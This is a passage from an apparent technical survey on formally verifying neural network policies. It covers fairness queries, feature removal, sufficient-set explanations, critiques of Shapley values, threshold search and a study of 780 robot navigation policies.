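Much of the experience with this query comes from fairness research. A lender may want to know whether a network that assesses loan applications ignores sex or race. A network is individually fair if any two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same prediction. The two-copy query checks this when feature i is the protected attribute.

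Biswas and Rajan (*Fairify*, 2022) ran this query on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, which predict income, credit risk or responses to bank marketing. A general-purpose solver settled only one in 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, divides the domain into parts, removes the neurons that stay inactive throughout a part, and passes the smaller network to the solver. It settled 19 networks within 30 minutes each, and three more when given an hour. All 22 answers were SAT, so none of these networks ignored its protected attribute across the whole domain.

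One pair Fairify found consists of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and, according to Biswas and Rajan, match in everything except race. Few such people exist. Fairify takes each attribute's range from the training data but allows any combination of values within those ranges.

The answer SAT also gives no idea of how much a network uses the attribute. Two of the credit-risk networks, with 23 and 24 neurons, both got SAT for sex. Fairify divided their domain into 201 parts and found counterexamples in 195 parts for one network and in only 2 for the other. (One verdict for each network applies only to a trimmed version, from which Fairify had also removed neurons that merely seemed inactive.)

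The second network looks much fairer, possibly because it gives nearly everyone the same answer. It is right 70.67% of the time, and about 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks. A network with a constant output ignores every feature. Zangooei and colleagues warn that a constant policy also passes their own properties trivially, and they recommend checking those properties on policies that already earn a high reward.

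*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes a share of the input domain on which a network provably ignores an attribute such as sex. Its example is a tiny hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. The network accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects the matching man.

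FairQuant can't settle the whole domain at once, so it splits the domain by score. For scores of 4 and 5, it proves that sex makes no difference, which covers 12 of the 30 pairs (40%). A score of 3 adds another 20%. FairQuant keeps splitting until it has settled every part or reached a limit, so the final share is a lower bound. On larger networks, FairQuant often finished in seconds, while Fairify often ran for 30 minutes and certified little or nothing.

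The share of the input domain affected can differ from the share of people affected, because the domain gives improbable applicants as much weight as common ones. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) counted actual test cases. With ordinary training, changing the sensitive attribute changed the prediction for more than 74% of cases in a law-school dataset and 3.2% in a census dataset. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) looks for sets larger than a pair, in which the inputs differ only in protected attributes but get different outcomes.

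A standard robustness check also tests whether changes to an input alter the output, but it starts from one fixed input. Extended to the whole domain, it would try to prove that every applicant gets the same answer. Kim and colleagues gave alpha-beta-CROWN a merged network with two copies. It found counterexamples in seconds but was not effective at proving fairness. Zangooei and colleagues adapted the same solver to their two-copy queries and found that it did better when it split input ranges instead of splitting on neurons. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) searches for unfair pairs by exploring paths through the two copies, and identifies the explosion in the number of paths as the main obstacle to proofs.

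### Removing a feature and checking the policy again

Another approach is to remove a feature and check whether the policy still does its job. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this with a method called VERINTER. It sets all the weights leading out of one input to zero, so the policy behaves as if that feature were always 0. VERINTER then builds a model of every state the edited policy can reach from the initial state, and a model checker calculates the exact probability of a given outcome.

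In a grid world with moving obstacles, removing the agent's x-position from the policy's input cut the probability of avoiding collisions from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi simulation, removing the passenger's x-position left the probability of finishing two jobs at 1.

A fall in probability like the first one shows that the policy uses the feature. If the policy ignored x-position on a domain that included zero, the edited policy would take the same actions as the original in every state, and the probability couldn't change. But if the feature never really takes the value zero, as with age in an adult ward, the fall may only show how the policy handles an unrealistic value. The taxi result is weaker evidence because the edited taxi may take a different route and still finish both jobs. It shows only that the taxi doesn't need the feature for this outcome.

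VERINTER builds on the tool COOL-MC, which can also test more than one replacement value. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a "feature abstraction" that sorts a feature's values into groups. In each state, the abstracted policy may take any action that the original policy would take for some value in the same group. The model checker then finds the best and worst probabilities these choices can produce.

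Suppose we put all the feature's values into a single group. If every state then has only one available action, the policy ignores the feature in those states, and COOL-MC has in effect answered the two-copy query by trying every value. If some states have several available actions but the best and worst probabilities are equal, the feature affects the policy's actions but not the probability of that outcome.

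| Test | Values the feature takes | What it compares | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-copy query | any two in the domain | actions | the whole input domain |
| Feature removal | its real value, then 0 | probability of an outcome | those each policy reaches |
| Feature abstraction | any in the same group | best and worst probability | those any permitted action reaches |

The last two methods need a model of the environment that fits in memory. On a laptop with 8 GB of RAM, COOL-MC handled a collision-avoidance task on an 11 × 11 grid, with about 1.8 million reachable states, but failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

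In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied feature removal to a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The environment is a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records, with 717 states and 47 features per patient. The policy achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this environment. Removing the feature that records the fluid dose from the previous four hours lowered the survival probability most. A second method, which shuffles a feature's values between states and counts how often the action changes, ranked that feature as the most important in 93.4% of states.

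Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That would be a shortcut, because the link between past doses and the patient's condition may not hold elsewhere. The removal test supports the claim that the policy uses the previous dose, but the claim that it uses hardly anything else needs more evidence, because other features can still often change the action even if the previous dose ranks first in most states. Searching for patients with the same previous dose but different treatments would directly test whether that feature alone is enough to determine the decision.

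### Two features with the same information

Suppose a robot has two nearness sensors that always agree, and its policy brakes if the larger reading is at least 0.5. If the domain contains only inputs on which the sensors agree, no two inputs differ in just one sensor. Both two-copy queries then return UNSAT, so by the definition the policy ignores each sensor, even though the two together determine everything it does. Removing one sensor at a time doesn't reveal this dependence either, because the other still supplies the larger reading, but the robot never brakes if both are removed.

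If each feature has its own range and the domain allows every combination, a policy that ignores features i and j separately also ignores them as a pair. Changing i and then j turns any input into another that differs only in those two features. The halfway input is in the domain, and neither step changes the action, so both inputs get the same action. This argument fails for the two nearness sensors because the halfway input is outside the domain.

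Allowing every combination of feature values also allows impossible inputs, though. Pensieve receives both the throughput and the download time of recent video segments. For a segment of a given size, higher throughput means a shorter download, but Zangooei and colleagues test the effect of raising throughput while keeping download times the same. Some of the resulting pairs may describe histories that can't occur. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the ranges when a counterexample looks unrealistic, while Eliyahu and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing one of the two features. Restricting a query to observed inputs can exclude too many inputs. Probably no two patient profiles in the sepsis benchmark differ in exactly one of their 47 features, so a two-copy query limited to those profiles would return UNSAT for every feature, whether or not the policy uses it.

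A better query for linked features lets the whole group differ between the copies, while keeping both inputs realistic and everything else fixed. For the robot, this query immediately returns SAT. But someone has to suspect the link before writing the query. The taxi that did not need the passenger's x-position may have had the same information from another input, and the published result for that one feature can't show whether it did.

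### Features that matter only in rare states

The definition is strict, so a single pair of inputs is enough for SAT. If floor colours run from −0.1 to 1, the braking policy is right about almost every floor. A negative colour stops it from braking only when nearness is between 0.5 and 0.6, and these failures make up less than half a percent of the domain. The two-copy query still returns SAT, as it does for colours from −1 to 1.

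Dividing the domain and repeating the query, as Fairify does, shows where the feature matters. The answer is UNSAT for nearness below 0.5, because the robot never brakes there, and from 0.6 upwards, because it always does. A feature can be important even if it affects the policy's choice in only a small share of states. A policy should respond to a smoke detector even if smoke appears in one state out of a million, and an UNSAT answer for the detector would be alarming.

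### One decision and a whole run

Suppose the braking robot also has a wetness sensor, and all the weights on it are zero. The policy then ignores wetness on every domain. But the robot slides further on a wet floor, so it is nearer to the obstacle at the next step and may brake sooner than on a dry floor. The solver could therefore return SAT if the system were unrolled over several steps and the query compared two runs that differ at the start only in wetness. The policy would still be responding only to nearness, and the difference would come from the floor. The robot might also crash because it ignores wetness, so a feature the policy ignores can still affect how well its decisions turn out.

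When a policy receives a history of measurements, a query about one input position can miss a feature's effect. Aurora has ten inputs for the sending ratio, and each measurement moves from the newest position to the oldest as time passes. If a policy ignored the newest position but acted on the fifth, a query about the newest position would return UNSAT, even though the same measurement would change the sending rate four steps later. A query to test whether Aurora ignores the sending ratio therefore has to let all ten positions differ between the copies.

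In the sepsis benchmark, the dose the policy chooses at one step becomes part of its input at the next. A patient's condition can therefore influence later treatment through an earlier dose, even if the later decision depends only on that dose.

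## Input features that are enough to fix a decision

A policy may use a feature in general but not need it in a particular state. To find out why a policy chose an action in one state, an engineer can look for a few features whose values together force that action. The engineer holds those features at their current values, lets all the others vary, and checks whether the action can change.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

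Suppose a policy chooses action a in state v. A set of features is sufficient if the policy also chooses a for every input in the domain that matches v on those features. In the solver query, P fixes the features in the set to their values in v and lets the others take any value in the domain, while Q requires an action other than a. An UNSAT result proves that the set is sufficient. The query needs only one copy of the network because it compares the action chosen for each input with a, which is already known.

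The set of all features is always sufficient, so only smaller sets are informative. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. A minimal sufficient set is also called an abductive explanation. A set of features is contrastive if changing only those features can change the action.

Take a robot with three yes-or-no features, where 1 means yes: x1 is an obstacle ahead, x2 is high speed, and x3 is a red floor. Its policy brakes if

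ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x3 ≥ 1.

So it brakes on every red floor, and on other floors only when it is moving fast towards an obstacle. In the state (1, 1, 1) it brakes. These are the results of holding some of the features at 1 and freeing the rest:

| Features held | Answer | Input without braking |
|---|---|---|
| any two | UNSAT | none |
| floor | UNSAT | none |
| obstacle | SAT | (1, 0, 0) |
| speed | SAT | (0, 1, 0) |
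| none | SAT | (0, 0, 0) |

The minimal sufficient sets are {floor} and {obstacle, speed}, and {floor} is the minimum one. The minimal contrastive sets are {obstacle, floor} and {speed, floor}.

### Freeing one feature at a time

A greedy algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set with one query per feature. It starts by holding every feature, then frees them one by one. If freeing a feature lets the action change, the algorithm holds that feature again and keeps it in the set. For the robot, it might go like this:

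1. Free the obstacle. Speed and floor still force braking (UNSAT), so the obstacle stays free.
2. Free the speed. The floor alone still forces braking (UNSAT), so the speed stays free.
3. Free the floor. The robot may now fail to brake (SAT), so the algorithm keeps the floor.

The result is {floor}. In the opposite order, the algorithm frees the floor first, and then has to keep both speed and obstacle. One pass is enough in either case, because a feature the algorithm has kept can't become unnecessary later. Freeing more features only gives the solver more inputs to choose from.

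Finding a minimum sufficient set can take exponentially many queries, but contrastive sets help because a set is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If a set shares no features with some contrastive set, changing the features in that contrastive set can change the action while the first set stays fixed, so the first set isn't sufficient. Conversely, if a set isn't sufficient, some change to the remaining features changes the action, so those remaining features form a contrastive set that shares no features with the first set.

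A set that shares a feature with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. For the robot, the only minimal hitting sets of {obstacle, floor} and {speed, floor} are {floor} and {obstacle, speed}. A program can therefore collect the minimal contrastive sets and pass them to an optimizer that searches for the smallest hitting set. That problem is NP-hard too, but existing optimizers can often solve it.

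Each query takes a lot of computation on larger networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first searches for sufficient sets in a smaller, simplified network, built so that any set sufficient there is also sufficient in the original. These sets can include more features than necessary, so the method removes features as it restores detail to the network, until the set is provably minimal for the original.

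### Signs of a shortcut

Suppose the robot's designers meant it to brake for obstacles. The set {floor} proves that a red floor alone is enough to make it brake. The proof covers every input in the domain with a red floor, including those with no obstacle.

An engineer who ran the greedy algorithm in the other order would have got {obstacle, speed}, which is also correct, and might have stopped there. That set proves that speed and an obstacle are enough, but something else could also be enough, so a single minimal set can't rule out that a policy uses an incidental feature. A better test is to hold only the suspect feature fixed and free everything else, which takes one query, or to run the greedy algorithm with the intended features first.

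An incidental feature that appears in every sufficient set is stronger evidence of a shortcut. This happens when changing that feature alone can change the action. In the state (0, 0, 1), for instance, the robot brakes only because the floor is red, so every sufficient set contains floor colour. If the same holds in most states where the robot brakes, its braking depends mainly on floor colour. (A feature that the policy ignores throughout the domain never appears in a minimal sufficient set.) Whether relying on floor colour is a shortcut still depends on the task, since red paint might mark places where robots ought to stop.

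### Explaining a whole run

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends sufficient sets to runs of k steps. Each step has its own set of features, which may be empty. Together, these sets are sufficient if every run that has the same values for those features and follows the environment's transition rules also has the same k actions.

Suppose the robot goes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1) and brakes both times. The floor colour is a minimum sufficient set for each state. Joining the two sets gives two features, the floor colour at step 1 and at step 2. But if the colour can't change between steps, fixing it at step 1 also fixes it at step 2, so one feature is enough. Joined sets are always sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary because joining them doesn't account for what one state implies about the next.

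Bassan and colleagues compare four methods. One puts all k steps into a single query with k copies of the network, which is slow. Another explains each step separately and combines the results.

A third method works forwards, reducing the features for step 1, then those for step 2 with the transition rules included, and so on. The features already chosen force the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network.

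The last method starts from contrastive sets. It finds a change that would alter the action at one step and checks whether that change could occur there. For example, the floor at step 2 can change only if the floor at step 1 also changes. The method drops changes that are impossible whatever happened earlier, then computes the smallest hitting set of the remaining contrastive sets.

Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, a policy moves around a 10 × 10 grid using eight features: its own coordinates, the target's coordinates, and four obstacle sensors. Its network has two layers of eight neurons. TurtleBot is a wheeled robot with seven distance sensors and readings for the angle and distance to its target. Its network has two layers of 32 neurons. They took 100 runs of each task, with 6 to 14 steps in GridWorld and 6 to 8 for TurtleBot, and explained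 the first step, the first two steps, and so on. This gave 931 cases for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step. The averages below cover only the cases that each method solved.

| Method | GridWorld: features | Time | Solved | TurtleBot: features | Time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Minimal sets* | | | | | | |
| All steps in one query | 33 | 304 s | 98% | 6 | 1,084 s | 91.2% |
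| Each step alone | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% | 24 | 1 s | 100% |
| Forwards | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% | 6 | 764 s | 97.1% |
| *Minimum sets* | | | | | | |
| All steps in one query | 14 | 405 s | 29.8% | 6 | 2,228 s | 27.1% |
| Each step alone | 35 | 4 s | 98.3% | 17 | 77 s | 100% |
| Forwards | 7 | 1,396 s | 17.9% | 6 | 637 s | 28.8% |
| Backwards | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% | 5 | 267 s | 96.8% |

Explaining each step separately is fast, but the backwards method finds sets that are about a fifth as large in GridWorld and less than a third as large for TurtleBot. The TurtleBot runs suit this method because every action except perhaps the last is a 30-degree turn, which shifts six of the seven distance readings over by one sensor. Holding one reading therefore fixes another at the next step.

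In GridWorld, the largest set from the single query had 32 features, while the largest from the backwards method had 16. This difference is hard to reconcile with the other results, because methods that find minimum sets should agree on the size, and the backwards method solved nearly every case.

In one GridWorld run of eight steps, five of the 64 feature values were enough to force the whole path: four from the first step and one sensor reading from the sixth. A set like this could expose a shortcut. If it left out the target's coordinates, the policy would take the same path wherever the target was.

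A set of features can be sufficient under this definition but reveal nothing about the policy. For example, if the set includes the robot's position at steps 1 and 2, it fixes the action at step 1 under any policy, because only one move leads from the first position to the second. The forwards method avoids this problem because its query about an action includes no later states.

### Relevant variables in safety proofs

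Planning researchers have used the greedy algorithm to choose conditions for the state-grouping method described earlier. That method sometimes finds an unsafe path through the groups that no real run can follow, because the policy acts differently in the states it reaches. The method then needs a new condition to separate two states in the same group, a reachable state s and a state w in which the policy takes the unsafe path's action. The older version added a condition for every variable on which s and w differ.

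*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues) adds conditions only for variables that matter to the policy's choice in w. Its greedy algorithm frees variables in order, starting with those to which the network's outputs are least sensitive, and lets each freed variable move up to a fraction ε of the way from w to s. A binary search then looks for the smallest ε at which at least one variable matters.

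The extra solver time was negligible, but the benefit was unclear. On 18 planning problems, versions with this selection were fastest on seven, versions that used every variable were fastest on five, and choosing variables at random was fastest on one. On nine problems, all versions, including the random one, had running times of the same order of magnitude. The selection added fewer conditions at each repair of this kind, but the method then needed more repairs. These experiments measured the speed of safety proofs, so they don't test whether the chosen variables would help a person understand the policy.

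### The dispute with attribution scores

Most tools for explaining a decision give each feature a score. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Anchors instead produces an if-then rule that resembles a sufficient set, but it checks the rule only on samples, so the rule may have exceptions.

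Bassan and colleagues tested whether the top features from LIME and SHAP were sufficient, taking as many from each tool as the backwards method had found necessary. For single steps, LIME's features were sufficient in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's in 2% and 23%. For two steps, no figure was above 2%, and from six steps on, every figure was zero. The test is strict because a tool fails if it needs even one feature more than the minimum. Still, an engineer who treated the top-scoring features as the cause of an action would usually be wrong about these policies.

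The stronger criticism is that even exact Shapley values can mislead. Let φ(S) be the network's average output when the features in S keep their current values and the others vary at random. The Shapley value of feature i, among n features, is

Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (φ(S with i) − φ(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. It measures how much holding feature i moves the average output, averaged over the orders in which one could hold the features.

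Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They give a decision tree with four binary features that outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0 and the only minimal sufficient set is {2, 3, 4}, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.1719, while the other three features have −0.1198 each.

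They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. The first error occurred in about 10% of individual decisions and the second in about 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

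One reply is that relevance and Shapley values are different measures, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, answer that when someone flips a decision by changing as few features as possible, none of those features is irrelevant. This follows from the hitting-set duality, because the changed features form a minimal contrastive set, so it restates their idea of relevance more than it defends it.

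The reply seems right for this example. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 0, and holding it at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. An explanation of the function's overall rule therefore needs to include feature 1, and a two-copy query would return SAT for it. But the score would mislead someone who only wants to know why this particular output is 0, because feature 1 isn't needed to explain that.

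Another reply is to keep Shapley's formula but change what it averages. *The Explanation Game* (2025) does this and reports a version without the known flaws. To see that such a version is possible, let φ(S) be 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so irrelevant features always score 0. In the four-feature example, features 2, 3 and 4 would each score 1/3. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead builds scores from the minimal sufficient sets alone. This rules out the Shapley value, whose formula also needs the values of other sets. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) surveys the continuing search for rigorous scores.

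### Freed features and impossible inputs

Sufficient sets share a weakness with the two-copy query, because the freed features can take combinations of values that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a program that sorts images into zeros and ones. A few pixels might be enough to fix the program's answer for every real picture of a digit. But if the freed pixels can form a cat, the answer may change, in which case the solver rejects a set that would have been a good explanation.

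The obvious remedy is to exclude unrealistic inputs from the query. To do this, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract if-then rules from the training data. In one example, a model predicts that a married salesman has a high income, and the only minimal sufficient set contains his education, marital status, occupation and family relationship (husband). One extracted rule is that every husband is married. With that rule in the query, the set no longer needs marital status, and changing his marital status alone no longer counts as a way to change the prediction. Yu and colleagues also found that the measured correctness of LIME, SHAP and Anchors can improve significantly under such rules, so impossible inputs may account for some of these tools' apparent errors.

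However, rules extracted from training data can hide the shortcuts a policy has learned. Suppose a robot brakes only for red floors, and in training the floor was red wherever there was an obstacle. The extracted rule would be "if obstacle, then red floor". Among inputs that satisfy this rule, an obstacle always leads to braking, so {obstacle} is a minimal sufficient set even though the policy never uses the obstacle reading. The rule excludes inputs with an obstacle but no red floor, which are exactly the ones that would reveal the shortcut. It is safer to exclude only inputs that can't occur anywhere, such as an unmarried husband.

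Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe the same problem and propose a partial solution. A set covers the possible inputs in which its values hold, and they discard a sufficient set if another covers all the same inputs and more. For the robot, {floor} covers every input with a red floor, including some without an obstacle, while {obstacle} covers only those with both, so they would discard {obstacle}. If floors were red exactly where there were obstacles, the two sets would cover the same inputs, and nothing in the restricted domain could distinguish them.

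### What realism costs

Checking an ordinary sufficient set takes one solver query. Checking Cooper and Amgoud's version is harder because it also requires showing that no other set covers more, and each other set needs its own query. They prove that this check is complete for a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

They also offer a faster alternative that tests sets of features only against a sample of inputs. With m inputs and n features, finding a minimal set takes time proportional to at most mn², even without access to the network's internals. The result holds only for the sample, so explanations of different decisions can contradict each other. For example, a sample might suggest that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk and that an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs, but these explanations conflict for a platypus, which does both.

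Another approach is to train a second model to recognize realistic inputs and add it to the query as a filter. Amir and colleagues show that the filter can account for most of the difficulty. Finding a smallest sufficient set for a simple linear classifier takes polynomial time, but adding a neural network as the filter makes the problem harder than NP, under the usual assumptions. If the policy is already a neural network, the problem stays in the same complexity class because one network can combine the policy and the filter, though each query still gets larger.

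Building a good filter is the greater difficulty, since recognizing realistic inputs can be harder than the policy's own task. If the filter wrongly rejects real inputs, the solver may approve a set of features that isn't sufficient in practice, and if it accepts unrealistic inputs, the solver may find them and reject a sufficient set.

*FAME* (2026) avoids the need for a filter by letting the freed features move only a little from their current values. Most inputs in such a small region are probably realistic, but the resulting sets guarantee the decision only within that region. In the earlier braking policy with a continuous colour scale, for example, when nearness is 0.7 and the floor colour is 0, changing the colour by up to 0.1 never stops the robot from braking. A minimal set for that region therefore leaves out floor colour, even though changing the colour to −0.3 does stop the robot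 from braking.

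## Finding the rule a policy follows

A sufficient set explains a policy's decision in one state, while a rule such as "brake whenever an obstacle is near" covers many. A solver can check whether a policy follows such a rule throughout an input domain. Often an engineer can guess the form of a rule but not the number in it, such as how near the obstacle has to be, and can use a series of queries to find that number.

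### From a suspected rule to a query

Suppose the suspected rule is "if condition C holds, the policy takes action a". The engineer writes C into P and "an action other than a" into Q. An UNSAT result then proves the rule.

The policy might also take action a when C doesn't hold. To check this, the engineer runs the reverse query, in which P requires C to be false and Q requires action a. If both queries return UNSAT, the policy takes action a exactly when C holds.

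The earlier braking policy with two neurons brakes if its output is at least 0.5. A natural guess is that it brakes exactly when nearness is at least 0.5. For floor colours between 0 and 1, the output equals nearness, so both queries return UNSAT and the guess is right. For colours between −1 and 1, the reverse query still returns UNSAT, because a negative colour can only lower the output. But the original query returns SAT, because the robot doesn't brake at a nearness of 0.6 on a floor of colour −0.4. Over this wider range, a nearness of at least 0.5 is necessary for braking but not sufficient.

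### Threshold search

Threshold search finds the value at which a property starts or stops holding. Suppose floor colours run from −0.1 to 1, and the engineer wants to know how near an obstacle has to be before the robot always brakes. For a trial value t, P requires a nearness between t and 1, and Q requires an output below 0.5. The search works by bisection:

1. Find a low value of t for which the answer is SAT and a high value for which it is UNSAT.
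2. Run the query at the midpoint.
3. If the answer is SAT, the midpoint becomes the new low value. If it is UNSAT, the midpoint becomes the new high value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two values are as close together as required.

For the robot, the search can start with 0 and 1:

| Midpoint | Answer | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | SAT | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | UNSAT | 0.5 and 0.75 |
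| 0.625 | UNSAT | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | SAT | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 0.59375 | SAT | 0.59375 and 0.625 |
| 0.609375 | UNSAT | 0.59375 and 0.609375 |

The true threshold is 0.6, and ten queries narrow the interval containing it about a thousandfold. The engineer then has a proof that the robot always brakes above the high value, and a counterexample at or above the low value where it does not brake.

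Bisection finds the whole answer only if the solver's result switches once as t increases. It does here, because raising t only removes inputs from the domain, and removing inputs can't turn UNSAT into SAT. If P instead fixed nearness at exactly t, the result could switch back and forth, and bisection would find only one of the switches.

The same search can run on the output. An earlier query showed that Aurora, the policy that controls sending rates, can mistakenly slow down even on an excellent network. Amir and colleagues kept that query's input domain and searched for how much Aurora can lower its rate. In a few seconds, their tool finds a bound that the decrease never reaches.

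### Two Aurora rules with the same reward

Amir and colleagues also searched for the conditions under which Aurora fails to slow down when it should. Some networks have little room to queue packets and drop the excess, so delays stay low while packet loss raises the sending ratio. P keeps the delays near their minimum and requires all ten past sending ratios to lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Q requires an output of zero or more, meaning Aurora doesn't slow down. For a given U, bisection finds a value of L, to within 1, above which Aurora always slows down.

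Amir and colleagues then trained several Aurora policies on the same data until each had an average reward similar to the original's. In some of these policies, failures depended on the relative sizes of the past sending ratios. In every counterexample, the highest ratio was at least twice the lowest, and the policy behaved well when the ratios were closer together. In other policies, failures depended on the absolute values of the ratios.

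Training rewarded the two kinds of policy about equally, but they can act differently. Suppose a policy of the second kind always slows down if no ratio exceeds 5. It might not slow down after a steady history in which all ten ratios are 6, although a policy of the first kind would. It would slow down after a history that varies between 2 and 4.5, when a policy of the first kind might not.

The paper shows that both rules occur, but it gives no count of each kind, so we can't tell how common either is. Its example of the second kind also fits either rule. The policy always slows down if the ratios lie between 1 and some value M, but not if they can go slightly above M, and raising the upper limit also raises the largest possible proportion between two ratios. Searches with different upper limits can separate the rules, because doubling the upper limit U should double L if only proportions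 matter.

An engineer could also query the proportion rule directly. P would require every sending ratio to be at least 2, to exclude clear networks, and no ratio to be more than 1.9 times any other. The second condition takes 90 linear constraints, one for each ordered pair of the ten ratios. An UNSAT result would prove that the policy always slows down after any history that satisfies P.

### Counting the switches

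Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, built threshold search into the tool Reinfier. They use the term "breakpoint" for a value at which the answer switches. If a property has several open numbers, Reinfier varies all but one in regular steps and normally bisects on the last, which gives a series of points along the boundary. It also uses counterexamples to save queries. In the robot example, the solver might answer the query at 0.5 with a counterexample whose nearness is 0.58. The low value can then move straight to 0.58, because the same input is a counterexample at 0.58 too.

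Yang and colleagues tested an Aurora policy with low delays and sending ratios between v and 100. The breakpoint was v = 50.11, so the policy always slows down when all ten ratios lie between 50.11 and 100. The upper limit of 100 is just under twice the breakpoint, as the proportion rule predicts. If this policy follows that rule, the breakpoint mostly reflects the choice of upper limit, and a limit of 20 would give a breakpoint near 10. In that case, the result doesn't show that Aurora reacts reliably only when about one packet in 50 or fewer gets through. Yang and colleagues report results for only one upper limit.

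Another breakpoint is an upper limit on the output. With low delays and sending ratios between 2 and 100, the output always stays below 86, and Reinfier could not prove a tighter limit. A positive output means sending faster, so this policy can raise its rate sharply on a network that is losing at least half its packets.

Yang and colleagues use breakpoints to check whether a policy is intuitive. For example, as packet loss gets worse, a sensible policy should change from not always slowing down to always slowing down, and never change back. Reinfier steps through the range and counts the breakpoints, and the policy passes if there is at most one. Aurora passed all four such checks.

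At least three of these checks provide no information about Aurora, because any network would pass them. Raising v in the range from v to 100 only shrinks the input domain, and a theorem in the same paper shows that a property still holds when its input domain shrinks or more outputs are allowed. The answer can therefore switch at most once for any policy. The remaining check concerns delay. Its printed range, from v to 1.01, is empty at the reported breakpoint of 98.07, so there is probably a misprint.

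A narrow range that moves with v would make a better test. Suppose a robot brakes when nearness is between 0.3 and 0.5 or above 0.8. With the range from v to 1, the answer switches only once, at 0.8, and the robot passes. With nearness fixed at v, the answer switches at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, which shows that the robot doesn't brake between 0.5 and 0.8.

### 780 robot navigation policies

The largest study of this kind shows how much policies with nearly equal training scores can differ. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer a TurtleBot, the wheeled robot from the previous section, to a target without a map. The robot's seven distance sensors point 30 degrees apart. Each policy has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and three actions: move forward 5 cm, turn 30 degrees left, or turn 30 degrees right. The reward favoured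 progress towards the target, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for a collision.

The team used three training algorithms. DDQN learns to predict the future reward of each action, Reinforce directly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward, and PPO also adjusts the policy but limits how much it changes in each update. For each algorithm, they kept 260 policies with different amounts of training, five from each of 52 random seeds. All 780 policies succeeded at least 96% of the time in training.

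Three queries searched for avoidable collisions. P puts an obstacle within 18.5 cm of the robot, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and keeps every other reading at 20 cm or more, so the robot has room to turn. Q requires the policy to move forward, which leads to a collision within two steps.

Three more queries checked whether the robot could turn on the spot forever. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left, returns to the same inputs, and so repeats the two turns forever. Each turn needs its own copy of the network, so the query for this loop uses two copies, and a full circle of 12 turns in the same direction uses 12. The table gives the number of policies with each answer, first SAT (the unwanted behaviour can occur) and then UNSAT.

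| Behaviour | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits obstacle on the left | 259 / 1 | 255 / 5 | 196 / 64 |
| Hits obstacle ahead | 248 / 12 | 254 / 6 | 197 / 63 |
| Hits obstacle on the right | 258 / 2 | 252 / 8 | 207 / 53 |
| Alternates right and left | 260 / 0 | 145 / 115 | 214 / 45 |
| Circles to the left | 56 / 77 | 5 / 185 | 26 / 198 |
| Circles to the right | 56 / 61 | 120 / 97 | 30 / 198 |

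The collision queries usually took seconds, the alternating-loop queries minutes, and the full-circle queries hours. All the queries that reached the 12-hour limit, 9.6% of the total, were full-circle queries. Two other queries failed because of solver errors.

Of the 780 policies, 752 could have an avoidable collision: every DDQN policy, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. Only two policies passed all six queries, both from PPO. These results are compatible with a success rate of 96%, because the solver returns SAT if a single input satisfies the query, while the success rate depends on the situations that came up in training. However, PPO policies were more likely than Reinforce policies to get stuck alternating. Of the 125 full circles found in Reinforce policies, 120 went to the right, a bias that the other algorithms' policies didn't show.

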